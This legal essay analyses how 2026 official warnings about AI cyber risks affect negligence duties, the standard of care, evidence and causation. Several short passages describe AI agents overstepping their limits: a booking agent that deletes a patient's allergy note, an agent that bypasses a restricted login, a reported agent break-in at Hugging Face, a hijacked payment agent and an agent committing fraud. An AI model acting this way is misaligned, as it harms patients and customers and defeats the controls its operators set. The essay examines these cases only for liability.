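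Under both section 289 and *Stokes*, a firm that knows more than its competitors has to act on that knowledge. In *Baker*, two knitting companies with a better understanding of noise were potentially liable from the start of 1985, and the others only from 1990. The trial judge admitted that it was "not attractive" for firms with safety departments to be worse off than ignorant ones. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects a similar effect among AI developers, who may be discouraged by the threat of liability from investigating the risks of their own models. A firm has less to gain from avoiding official warnings, since a firm that should have read one is in nearly the same position as a firm that did. The incentive to stay ignorant is stronger for risks that a firm could discover only through its own tests.

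### How long a firm has to act

A defendant that knows about a danger still has to do some work before it can deal with it. Mustill J listed what an employer had to do about noise: identify the problem, find a possible solution, weigh it up, buy the equipment, persuade the workers to wear it, try it out and put it fully into effect. He gave the shipyards no extra time after 1963, apparently because the problem and the remedies had been familiar for years by then.

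Courts have given other employers longer. In *Baker*, the trial judge allowed two years to set up a hearing programme. The Court of Appeal cut this to six to nine months. The UK Supreme Court restored the two years, although Lord Mance acknowledged that there was little evidence on the point.

Firms responded very differently to *Stokes*. According to Hansard, the engineering group English Electric began six-monthly check-ups at once, while the medical officer of Rolls-Royce called the judgment "impracticable and unreasonable" and said the company was prepared to accept the liability. GKN, the defendant, examined 75 men in 1965 and 834 in 1968. The examinations were therefore feasible, but a willing employer took three years to build them up.

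Two years would be far too long for most of the precautions in the 2026 warnings. The periods in the deafness cases allowed time to survey factories and train a workforce, whereas an administrator can often narrow an AI agent's access in an afternoon. Replacing an old computer system that cannot be patched may take two years, and a court should allow for that, but it would also ask what the firm did in the meantime. A knitting mill could not stop its machines without closing, whereas a firm that switches off an AI agent usually just goes back to the way it worked the year before. A firm that starts using an agent after the warning has no claim to a period of adjustment, because it could have taken the precautions before it started.

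### General warnings and particular failures

Scientists in 1963 could not say with confidence what level of noise was harmful. *Noise and the Worker* gave only a general, rough guide that workers regularly exposed to 85 decibels for eight hours a day needed protection. That was still enough to fix the date from which the employers in *Thompson* should have known to protect their workers.

Equally official warnings about asbestos were not enough to establish liability in the Court of Appeal's *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2024). The Chief Inspector of Factories had described asbestos dust in industry as "highly dangerous" in 1938, and his 1949 annual report called for employers to prevent people from inhaling it "as far as possible" in new manufacturing uses. From about 1949 to 1960, Thomas White worked in a hospital laboratory where soft asbestos mats lay under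 the Bunsen burners. The mats gave off a little dust when someone moved or dropped them, for no more than 12 minutes in a working day. In 2020 he died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos.

The trial judge accepted that even this small exposure had materially increased the risk of the disease. He then asked what an expert would have told the hospital in the 1950s if it had sought advice. The expert would probably have said not to worry, because the prevailing view was that occasional, low-level exposure was harmless, and schools were using the same mats. The advice would have changed after 1965, when a scientific paper linked asbestos to mesothelioma. The Court of Appeal agreed that the judge had asked the right question and dismissed the family's appeal. It also dismissed a second claim, about a builder who had spent perhaps ten minutes a day sweeping up near carpenters who cut asbestos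 boards.

The White family lost partly because they served no expert report on working conditions and did not cross-examine the hospital's expert. But the builder's widow also lost, even though both sides in her case called experts.

The shipyards differ from the laboratory in how closely the defendant's situation matched the one in the warning. Anyone who read the 1963 booklet would have known that it applied to shipyards, but a hospital that read the factory inspector's reports could reasonably have thought that they were about factories. The useful test for an AI warning is therefore whether a competent adviser, reading it at the time, would have told this defendant to change something. The warning does not have to name the defendant's trade or predict the accident, because only the type of harm has to be foreseeable.

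Lawyers sometimes make broader claims about the warnings of 2026. In *Board and management briefing*, Bloch, Guyot and colleagues at the Australian law firm Allens conclude from the letters of APRA and ASIC that "companies are on notice". That is fair about the general danger of faster attacks. But they also suggest that boards ask whether regulators now expect firms to use AI to scan for flaws. If specialist lawyers could not get the answer from the letters, a court should not find that the letters made it obvious to a credit union. The letters put such a firm on notice that it had to review its scanning, but a claimant would need something more specific to prove that the firm should have bought an AI scanner.

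### Disputed and withdrawn warnings

Experts will disagree with some official warnings. Under the test in *Wyong*, this seldom helps a defendant deny that the risk was foreseeable, because a risk that a national cyber agency takes seriously is hardly fanciful, even if several professors think the agency is exaggerating. The disagreement matters more to how much the firm should have done. In England it could be decisive if most competent advisers sided with the professors, because the court in *White* cared about the advice the hospital would have received. On that reasoning, even a firm that consulted nobody can benefit from the sceptics' views, though its case would be more convincing if it had a memo from the time explaining why it agreed with them.

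In *Baker*, judges disagreed about how much weight to give a withdrawn draft directive. The European Commission published the draft in 1982, and it would have required ear protection at 85 decibels. Industry reacted with dismay, and the Commission withdrew the draft in 1984. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith was inclined to think that the draft had put every employer on notice. In the Supreme Court, Lord Mance gave it much less weight, pointing out that it was only a proposal for legislation and that nobody in the case was relying on any research behind it.

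His second point suggests how to treat an AI warning that an agency later withdraws. If the agency published test results and withdrew the document after a change of government, the results are still evidence of the risk. If it withdrew the document because the tests were wrong, a firm that relaxed its precautions afterwards has a good defence. If it withdrew the document after the harm occurred, the rule in *Roe* favours the claimant, because the court should consider what the firm could have read at the time of the harm and ignore the agency's later change of mind.

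### An agent that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a chain of twelve dental clinics uses an AI agent to manage bookings. Its instructions allow it to read patient records but not to change them, but its login lets it change anything. On 3 August 2026, three months after the Five Eyes agencies published their guidance on agents, the agent merges two records while tidying up duplicate files and deletes a note that the patient is allergic to penicillin. A dentist prescribes a form of penicillin, the patient nearly dies, and she sues the chain.

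The guidance came out before the accident, so judging the chain against it does not rely on hindsight. If the chain's head of IT had opened the announcement, the patient could prove actual knowledge. If nobody had, she would argue that a business with twelve clinics should have looked for official advice before giving an agent access to medical records, and she would probably succeed. A dentist working alone, whose software supplier had switched the agent on in a routine update, could more reasonably say that she had relied on the supplier.

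Three months was long enough because the chain only had to give the agent a login that could not edit records. If its records system offered no such login, replacing the system might have taken a year, but the chain could have gone back to taking bookings by hand.

The chain's lawyers would point out differences between the guidance and this case, but that is a weak defence. The guidance described a procurement agent that an attacker had hijacked to approve payments. It did not mention dentists or allergies, and nobody attacked the clinics. But the agencies had advised organisations never to give an agent broad access, and an adviser who read that in May would have told the chain to change the login. The chain did not need the guidance to know the danger of an allergy disappearing from a patient's file, because dentists record allergies to avoid that danger.

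The case would be harder if the chain had restricted the login properly and the agent had got around the restriction through an unknown flaw in the records software. The chain would then resemble Dr Graham, who had checked for every kind of crack he knew about. Whether the comparison holds depends on what a careful user of agents knew by 3 August. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. The patient would argue that this made the flaw foreseeable. The chain would reply that the incident involved an AI developer's own experiment, that no agency had yet told ordinary businesses to expect the same from a booking assistant, and that it had had at most a few weeks to take in the news.

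## How a warning raises or caps the level of care

A firm that should have known about a risk may still have acted reasonably in doing nothing about it. In *Baker*, the UK Supreme Court endorsed a distinction Hale LJ had drawn in an earlier case between deciding that an employer should have been aware of a risk and deciding that it should have taken particular steps to meet it. A warning can affect the second decision by making harm look more likely, which can justify a precaution that was previously too expensive. It can also recommend a precaution, against which the court can measure the defendant's conduct. A defendant that did everything the officials recommended may ask for that comparison itself.

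### Weighing the precaution against the risk

Learned Hand, an American appeal judge, set out the Hand formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a barge carrying government flour broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker and sank. The man in charge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time. Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Tugs were constantly moving barges around the busy wartime harbour, so Hand thought it fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours.

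Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, also treats these three considerations as the primary factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. Under the test in *Stokes*, an employer must weigh the likelihood of injury and its possible consequences against the effectiveness, expense and inconvenience of the precautions.

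Suppose an American payroll company installs security patches once a month. Installing them within a week would cost an extra $400,000 a year. If criminals broke in through an unpatched flaw, the people whose bank details the company holds would lose $10 million. At the start of 2026, the chance of such a break-in within a year is 2%. The expected loss is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000, so the company does not have to spend $400,000 to avoid that loss.

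In spring, a government agency warns that AI is helping criminals exploit software flaws faster. The company changes nothing, thieves get in, and the victims sue. Their expert testifies that AI had raised the chance of a break-in to 6%. On that figure, the expected loss was $600,000, and the company should have paid for faster patching. The company's expert puts the chance at 3%, which would make the expected loss $300,000 and the decision to carry on as before reasonable.

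Both experts accept everything in the warning, but they disagree about how much the threat it describes changed the risk for one payroll company. The case depends on whether that risk is above or below 4%, the break-even point. A general warning is poor evidence of this. Most of the 2026 warnings describe the direction of the change but not its size. The British ministers did give a figure, a doubling of AI cyber capabilities every four months, but it measures what the models can do, and a doubling of capability does not mean that a particular company is attacked twice as often. The effect of a warning also depends on the company's starting risk. If the risk doubles, a company that started at 2% reaches the break-even point, while one that started at 0.5% reaches only 1%.

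The victims therefore need evidence about the company's own risk, such as how many of its machines were exposed to the internet, what its security tests had found, and whether criminals had been attacking other payroll companies since the spring. A technical alert about a flaw in software that the company used would help them more than a minister's letter.

So far the example assumes that faster patching would have prevented every break-in. If it would have prevented only two thirds of them, the benefit at 6% falls to $400,000, which equals the cost of the precaution. But the victims can propose a cheaper precaution. Suppose the company could have patched only its internet-facing servers within a week, for $90,000 a year, and that this would have removed a third of the risk. The expected saving is about $67,000 at 2%, which is less than the cost, but $100,000 at 3%, which is more. The company's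 own expert has then conceded enough for the victims to win. A general warning is probably more dangerous to defendants when victims use it to argue for a cheap measure than for an expensive programme, because a small rise in risk is enough to justify the cheap measure.

Real trials rarely have figures this neat. Hand admitted in *Moisan v Loftus* (1949) that the factors in his formula can seldom be put into numbers, and American judges usually tell jurors about reasonable care without mentioning the formula. But it helps show whether a warning can, by itself, make old precautions inadequate. Section 3 refers to the *foreseeable* likelihood of harm. Criminals may have had better tools since February, but if a payroll company had no way of knowing this until an agency announced it in May, its foreseeable risk rose in May, and the announcement itself changed what the company had to do. If the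 trade press had reported the news widely since February, the announcement would change very little.

### When the recommended precaution becomes the yardstick

A claimant who cannot prove the probability of harm can instead compare what the firm did with what officials recommended. If a firm's AI agent makes a large payment that nobody approved, contrary to the Five Eyes agencies' guidance of May 2026, the claimant can argue that specialists had already weighed the risks against the burden of prevention and concluded that approval was worth requiring. The claimant must still prove negligence, but the firm should be ready to explain why it didn't follow the guidance.

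The argument becomes stronger when other firms adopt the recommendation, because following it is then also the custom of the trade. Under section 13 of the Restatement, departing from custom in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence, and following custom is evidence of care, but neither decides the case. If most banks required a person to approve their AI agents' payments by the end of 2027, a bank that did not would have to explain why, even though the agencies had no power over it.

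In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which involved official warnings of a kind, Hand explained why custom does not settle the case. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The government had broadcast forecasts of worsening weather, but neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters did not hear the forecasts and kept going. Few tug owners supplied receivers then. Hand held that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, and he found the tugs' owners liable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that his reasoning depended on the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

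A firm that ignores official cyber warnings because its competitors do is in a similar position to the tug owners. If hardly anyone in an industry had signed up for the free early warning service that the British ministers recommended, a judge who thought like Hand would not be persuaded by that excuse. English judges give a little more weight to industry practice. Mustill J, in a passage that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Baker*, said that it influences the standard, "although not decisively".

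Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published in 2023 for voluntary use. They argue that because American courts ask what is reasonable, and not merely what is common, a court can hold a developer to the framework even if most developers ignore it.

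This argument is right about what a court may do but is little help in predicting what it will do, because a judge who may ignore an industry's customs may also ignore a NIST document. A better argument starts from the weight that American courts give to industry safety standards, which van der Merwe and colleagues describe. Courts give a voluntary framework that weight when firms in the industry follow it. Some American legislatures have gone further and given a safe harbour to firms that follow a named framework.

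The NIST framework is also very general, so a developer that has done a little to identify, measure and manage its AI risks can claim to have followed it. Kierans and colleagues themselves want the next version to include detailed templates and to require firms to record how and why they traded one risk against another. Such records would contain something close to a Hand formula analysis, which would help the firm if its reasoning was good but hurt it badly if the reasoning was careless.

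American claimants would prefer to use negligence per se, because then they would not have to argue about what was reasonable. The doctrine applies if the defendant, without excuse, broke a statute meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect a group of people that includes the victim. In *Martin v Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied this reasoning to a man who had driven a buggy after dark without the lights required by statute.

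Official guidance does not trigger the doctrine of negligence per se because it is not mandatory. When a legislature requires lights on buggies, courts defer to its decision about what reasonable drivers must do, but a cyber agency that offers advice has made no such decision.

If the firm had not updated its risk assessment, a claimant could try to rely instead on the binding regulation behind the New York financial regulator's 2026 letters. But New York courts generally treat breach of an agency's regulation as only some evidence of negligence, and reserve negligence per se for breaches of statutes. The claimant would also have to show that a better risk assessment would have kept the thieves out.

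### When official guidance protects the defendant

Under section 16 of the Restatement, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but the jury may still find that the defendant should have done more. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise write that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient, unless the legislature has said otherwise. A firm that has only followed non-binding advice is unlikely to be treated better. Section 16 does protect a defendant completely in one situation, when the precaution it left out would have required it to break a statute. For example, if a privacy statute forbade a clinic to send patient records to an outside company, the clinic would not be negligent for failing to have that company's AI check them for errors.

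English law has sometimes been more generous to defendants who did what officials advised. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice saying that workers should not be exposed to more than 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15, and for 18 years the noise there was at or just above 85 decibels. Every three decibels doubles the energy of the sound, so 85 is much quieter than 90. She still lost some hearing, and the trial judge valued the damage at £5,000.

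Her employer could not say the risk was unforeseeable. The code stated that its limits were not guaranteed to remove all risk, because some people's ears are more sensitive than others. The judge thought it would be "futile to hide behind" the code on that point. But he found the employer had not been negligent, because the official guidance was clear and it would be too much to expect employers to ignore it and work out a stricter limit themselves. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court agreed with him by three votes to two.

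The judge had heard much evidence about how people used the code at the time. In 1976 a university noise unit held seminars for company lawyers and safety officers on how a reasonable and prudent employer should behave, and its notes treated 90 decibels as the limit. One engineer agreed at the trial that his advice had explained how to comply with the code, but not how to avoid foreseeable harm to the workforce.

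Mrs Baker's lawyers relied on statistical tables that showed the risk at each level of noise. Lord Mance pointed out that the tables had no obvious place to draw a line. For 60-year-olds who had worked for 40 years, the added risk of a certain degree of hearing loss was about 6% at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84. Somebody had to decide how much of this risk to tolerate in industry, and the department had done so.

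Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They thought that the code and other documents available by 1976 should have alerted employers to the danger of noise below 90 decibels, and that ear protection would not have cost too much. Their answer is better under the Hand formula, since ear muffs are cheap and deafness is permanent. The majority gave more weight to the fact that a government department had considered the problem and published a number.

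The code protected the two better-informed companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, for less time than it protected the others. Lord Mance would have treated all the employers alike. He said that the two companies had no secret research, that they had read the same public documents as everyone else and reached a more cautious view, and that the trial judge was in effect blaming them for being ahead of their industry but not far enough ahead. The majority disagreed. In 2026, a bank whose security team had advised in writing that monthly patching was no longer safe would therefore struggle to rely on a more relaxed official recommendation.

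Judges have disagreed about whether an official note on asbestos set a similar line. In 1970 the Factory Inspectorate published Technical Data Note 13, which gave the concentrations of asbestos dust at which inspectors would enforce the law. For most types of asbestos, this was two fibres per millilitre of air. Four years later a physics student at Birmingham University spent at least 52 hours measuring the speed of light in an underground tunnel that contained asbestos. He died of mesothelioma at 54. InsureReinsure reports that in *Williams v University of Birmingham* (2011) the Court of Appeal found no breach of duty, because a university in 1974 could not reasonably have foreseen an unacceptable risk from so little exposure. Aikens LJ called the note the best guide to what was acceptable and said the university was entitled to rely on it.

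In *Bussey v Anglia Heating* (2018), a plumber had cut asbestos cement pipes between 1965 and 1968. The trial judge found that the plumber's exposure was below the levels in the note and thought *Williams* obliged him to dismiss the claim. The Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case back to him. Jackson LJ said that the note was not a "bright line" even for the early 1970s, and still less for the years before it existed. Two of the three judges also disliked the phrase "acceptable risk". Underhill LJ said that any real risk of a fatal illness is significant, even if it is statistically small.

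Macpherson (2018), in *Bussey v Anglia Heating Limited*, agrees with the claimant's side that the note was guidance for inspectors on when to enforce the asbestos regulations and was not presented as setting a safe level. But an employer who had asked an inspector for advice in 1970 would probably have received an answer based on the note. Macpherson also finds it odd that, under the court's approach, an employer could be liable for exposing a worker to a certain amount of dust in 1966 but not for the same amount in 1971, when people understood the danger better.

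The Court of Appeal tried to reconcile these decisions in *White*, the hospital laboratory case. It followed *Bussey* in refusing to treat any official limit as a universal test, but accepted that such limits are relevant evidence of what a prudent employer would have believed to be safe. On this approach, a firm cannot win simply by showing that it stayed within an official limit, but it can use the limit to explain why it thought it was being careful.

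The noise code was also advice to employers, while the asbestos note was mainly about enforcement. Suppose a regulator announces that it will take action only against firms that take more than 30 days to fix critical flaws. A firm that took 25 days could cite the announcement in its defence, but a court that followed *Bussey* would still ask what the firm should have understood about its own systems. If a cyber agency had instead told firms that 30 days was a reasonable maximum, the firm would have an argument like the one that succeeded in *Baker*.

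Very few of the 2026 warnings give defendants a number to rely on, so the warnings are more likely to raise the level of care than to cap it. Even a defendant who had a number might not be able to rely on it for long. The knitting companies could rely on the noise code until the late 1980s partly because, as both sides agreed, knowledge about noise in their industry had hardly changed. Under *Stokes*, a firm must keep up with developing knowledge, and a patching deadline set before Mythos could be out of date within months.

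### Negligence in failing to use AI

English law gives professionals more latitude than factory owners. Under *Bolam* (1957), a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of the profession accepts as proper. Forty years later, the House of Lords added in *Bolitho* that the accepted practice must withstand logical analysis, as Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains. A doctor may therefore sometimes defend a practice that most colleagues have abandoned, if a responsible minority still has good reasons for it.

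The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied these principles to AI in its July 2026 legal statement. *Bolam* still applies when doctors use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce expects courts to consider industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the professional selected and tested the model, A&O Shearman reports. The taskforce also says that professionals should be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how an AI tool works, and that a solicitor who puts confidential papers into an insecure system is "highly likely" to be in breach, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. Like the taskforce's earlier statements, this one may become a standard that judges use.

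The taskforce also concludes that a professional can be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the taskforce's three examples. A radiologist does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among more similar transactions than people could check individually. A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

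The radiologist's case is another application of the Hand formula, with a low burden and a very serious loss. The solicitor's case is less demanding, because the solicitor only has to raise the possibility and the client can say no. A&O Shearman is uneasy about the general idea, because choosing between suitable tools is normally a matter of professional judgment. It thinks liability is likely only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. The taskforce treats AI as a tool like any other. Whether a professional should have used it depends on what a reasonable colleague of similar rank and specialism would have done, which in turn depends on guidance from professional bodies, "if any", and on expert evidence.

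In May, official guidance recommended using AI agents only for low-risk tasks, and in July the taskforce said that doctors could be negligent for not using AI. These statements are compatible because the May guidance was about agents that take actions by themselves, while the radiologist's system only points out suspicious areas on a scan that a doctor will read. A hospital that refused to buy the radiologist's system because of the May guidance would be misreading that guidance. But the guidance would be a good reason to refuse an agent that ordered patients' treatment without asking a doctor, and the taskforce's examples would not help a patient who complained about that refusal.

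The taskforce's reasoning could also apply to specialist firms that defend others against cyber attacks. If a security monitoring company's competitors use AI to find flaws before criminals do, a client who suffers a break-in could argue that a competent security company would have done the same. The payroll company in the earlier example does not present itself as a security expert, so what specialists do is weaker evidence against it. To prove that it should have bought an AI scanner, its victims would need to show that the scanner was worth its cost, and that either similar businesses were buying them or officials had clearly recommended them to such businesses.

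## How a warning gets into evidence, and what it cannot prove

The payroll company's victims can use the agency's warning only if the judge admits it in evidence. In an American court, the main obstacle is the rule against hearsay. A statement is hearsay if someone made it outside the trial and a party offers it to prove that it is true. The official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) explain that courts want witnesses to testify under oath, in person and subject to cross-examination, which is impossible with a letter.

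### A warning offered to show notice

A warning is hearsay if the victims offer it to prove that the danger was real, but not if they offer it only to show that the company had notice of the danger, because then it does not matter whether the agency was right. In 2010, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied this distinction to reports that patients had reacted badly to a drug. The reports were hearsay if offered to prove that the drug caused the reactions, but not if offered to show that the manufacturer should have known of a possible problem. When defendants in a case over the painkiller Tylenol objected that such reports were unreliable, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2016) answered, "Reliable or not, they are notice of some event".

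The claimant must still connect the document to the defendant. In *George v. Celotex Corporation* (1990), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, a widow sued over her husband's death from mesothelioma. She offered a 1947 report in which an engineer doubted the accepted safe level of asbestos dust. The report was unpublished, and the manufacturer did not belong to the trade association that received it. The judges said she could not use the report to show notice, because she had not proved that the manufacturer saw it or should have seen it. They did admit it under an exception for old documents, but that exception now covers only documents from before 1998, so it will not help with AI warnings.

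Most of the 2026 warnings were public from the start, so notice is rarely a problem. But remarks made at an APRA and ASIC roundtable would have put only the firms that attended on notice until the regulators published their paper on 27 August.

### A warning offered to prove the risk

The payroll victims also want to prove that attacks really had become more likely, and for that purpose the warning is hearsay. They would rely on Rule 803(8), the exception for public records. In a civil case, it covers a public body's factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the other side shows that the source or the circumstances are untrustworthy.

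The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy training aircraft crashed in Alabama in 1982, killing the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, blaming a loss of engine power. A Navy investigator had written that it was "almost impossible to determine exactly what happened", but that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from another aircraft. The trial judge let the jury see that conclusion, and the manufacturer won. The Supreme Court held that "factual findings" can include an investigator's opinions if they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. A court may judge trustworthiness by how promptly the investigator worked, how skilled he was, whether he held a hearing, and whether he might have been biased because he expected a lawsuit.

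In *Guthrie v. Ball et al.*, a 2014 case, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee applied the exception to an official warning. A doctor had prescribed patches of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, to a man who later died. Three years before the treatment, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent doctors an alert about deaths linked to the patches. The doctor objected that the agency had relied on unspecified "reports". The judge admitted the alert anyway, noting that it named the brand, came out before the treatment and was not a draft.

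The FDA document in *Toole v. McClintock* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 1993) had none of these advantages. Brenda Toole's breast implants ruptured in 1988, and at trial her lawyers used a 1990 paper in which the FDA proposed findings about the risks of implants. The appeals court ordered a new trial. The paper came too late to show what the manufacturer should have known, it did not discuss this manufacturer's implants, and the agency had taken its findings from medical journals and was still inviting comments. In the final version, the FDA admitted misciting 29 references and was much less sure about cancer. Law Journal Newsletters' *Case Notes* (2006) reports that another appeals court upheld the exclusion of a preliminary warning letter about a children's product.

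By these standards, a technical alert about a named piece of software should usually be admitted. The UK AI Security Institute's test results are also findings from an investigation, although a defendant would point out that the institute revised its assessment of Mythos within weeks. The International AI Safety Report reviews other people's research, which was one of the objections in *Toole*. The Five Eyes call to action is even harder to fit within the exception because it consists largely of advice and predictions. Its statement that the timeline for change was "not years, it is months" is a forecast, though it may well have been right. The victims would do better to call an expert, who may rely on hearsay if others in the field reasonably do so, and whom the defence can cross-examine.

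Even when a document passes these tests, Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called this an extraordinary remedy that judges should use sparingly. Harm to the defence is not enough to justify exclusion. In *Toole*, however, the lawyers told jurors that nobody could challenge the FDA's paper as biased, and the appeal judges thought its claims about cancer were highly and unfairly prejudicial. For similar reasons, a judge might let jurors read an AI warning's advice on patching but remove a passage about threats to national security.

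A defendant can also insist that jurors hear the rest of a document. Rainey's husband had written to the Navy investigator to argue that the engine had failed. At trial, the manufacturer's lawyers asked him about two passages that seemed to support their theory, and the judge stopped his lawyer from bringing out the letter's main point. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so. So if a claimant reads out ASIC's phrase "a step-change in capability", the defence may read out "These are not new expectations".

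English and Australian courts are less strict about hearsay in civil cases. Under England's Civil Evidence Act 1995, a judge cannot exclude evidence merely because it is hearsay, but must consider how much weight to give it. Australia's Evidence Act 1995, which governs the federal courts and has been largely copied by several states, keeps the hearsay rule but weakens it. A court that admits a warning to show notice may generally also use the warning as evidence of the risk, unless the judge limits its use. Judges in both countries usually try such claims without a jury, so prejudice is less of a concern.

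### Proving that the firm received it

An agency's mailing list shows that the agency sent the warning, and the firm's mail server shows that it arrived, but neither proves that anyone read it. A forwarded email is better evidence that someone did. American courts do not treat what employees write about their own work as hearsay when a claimant uses it against their employer. Suppose the payroll company's security manager forwarded the warning with the comment "this is us, we still patch once a month". The victims could use her email to prove both that the company knew of the warning and that it patched monthly.

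Board packs, the papers that directors receive before a meeting, usually qualify as business records if the company prepares them routinely. A pack proves that the directors had the letter. To prove that they discussed it, a claimant would normally turn to the minutes. Gaps in the records can count as well. Under Rule 803(7), if a company regularly logs its decisions on patching and the log is empty for the three months after the warning, the victims may offer the gap as evidence that nobody made a decision. A company that keeps no log avoids this problem but will have trouble proving that it did anything. (Some statutes keep certain safety reports out of court altogether.)

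A record showing that people read the warning and did nothing is damaging, but it does not by itself prove negligence or justify punitive damages. In *Toole*, the trial judge thought punitive damages were justified because the evidence showed that the manufacturer knew its implants were likely to rupture under the treatment the plaintiff received. The appeal judges disagreed. Alabama law allowed punitive damages only if the company knew that injury was likely, but probably fewer than 1% of such treatments caused a rupture, and the manufacturer had warned doctors. By that reasoning, a payroll company that knew it faced a 6% chance of a break-in would probably avoid punitive damages. The risk of punitive damages would be greater if an employee had read the warning and asked for an inexpensive fix, and a manager had refused without giving a reason.

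### Duty and purely financial loss

A firm can read every warning and still owe the claimant nothing, and in cyber cases the most common reason is the economic loss rule. Ohio's version generally bars a claimant from recovering in tort for financial loss that isn't accompanied by personal injury or property damage, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio explains in *Brickman v. Maximus, Inc* (2023). A federal appeal court, quoted in the National Law Review, said it applied the rule to data breaches because the rule "cabins what could otherwise be open-ended negligence liability".

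A warning cannot help a claimant overcome this rule. If a large cloud provider fails for a day, thousands of businesses will foreseeably lose sales. Courts limit the duty because there are too many foreseeable losses, so proving that one loss was especially foreseeable does not address their concern.

The economic loss rule has exceptions, and its limits vary by state. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Can Data Breach Claims Survive the Economic Loss Rule?* that the rule's role depends on whether the parties have a contract. Parties with a contract can agree in advance who will bear a loss, and courts should respect that agreement. Strangers have no such opportunity, so tort law may be needed to make a careless firm pay for the costs it imposes on them. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, hackers stole employees' bank and tax details from a medical centre's computers. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the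 employer had a duty to its employees to protect the data and that the economic loss rule did not bar their claim, though courts elsewhere have ruled differently on data breaches.

English and Australian judges are also generally reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, but they make exceptions, for example where a professional has taken responsibility for a client's money. The accounting firm whose agent paid a false invoice therefore could not rely on that reluctance against its client.

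AI agents may expose more people to losses that fall under the rule. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Under existing American negligence law, the consumer has no claim against the developer, because the developer had no duty to prevent that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. Until courts do so, a warning that AI agents can commit fraud will do little to help people who lose only money to such an agent.

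### Whether the precaution would have worked

The claimant must also prove that the precaution would probably have prevented the harm. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) discusses a train driver who fails to sound the horn before a crossing. A careless motorist then pushes a stationary car onto the track, and the train hits it. The man in the car has a case against the train driver only if the horn would have saved him, perhaps by prompting him to put on his emergency brake.

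The payroll victims gained an advantage by proposing a cheap precaution, but they can lose it when they have to prove causation. They could easily show that the company should have spent $90,000 on patching its internet-facing servers within a week. But this would have removed only a third of the risk, so without further evidence it probably would not have stopped the break-in. The more expensive programme would have prevented two thirds of break-ins, which makes causation easier to prove but the cost harder to justify. The victims can escape this difficulty if investigators find out how the thieves got in. The cheap precaution would have worked if the thieves used a flaw in an internet-facing server for which a patch had been available for 20 days, but neither precaution would have worked if they used a stolen password.

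Claimants sometimes have to prove what a person would have done with better information. In *Toole*, the surgeon testified that he would have warned his patient if he had known that ruptures were even slightly common, and the appeal judges thought the jury could rely on that testimony. A security manager might similarly testify that she would have fixed a flaw if her employer had passed on a regulator's letter about it. The defence would argue that such testimony is easy to give afterwards, and would examine how she had handled earlier letters.

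### The criminal in the middle

Most losses from cyber attacks are caused by criminals whom the victims cannot sue successfully. Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, explains that people who commit violent crimes usually have neither money nor insurance, so their victims sue someone who made the crime possible. Suing a hacker abroad is even less likely to succeed.

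Judges once tended to treat the last wrongdoer as the only legal cause of the harm, an approach the Restatement (Third) rejects. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to do wrong. Under section 34, the careless person is then liable for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts that a Colorado appeal court took a similar view, holding that a crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks. The jury can divide the damages between everyone at fault.

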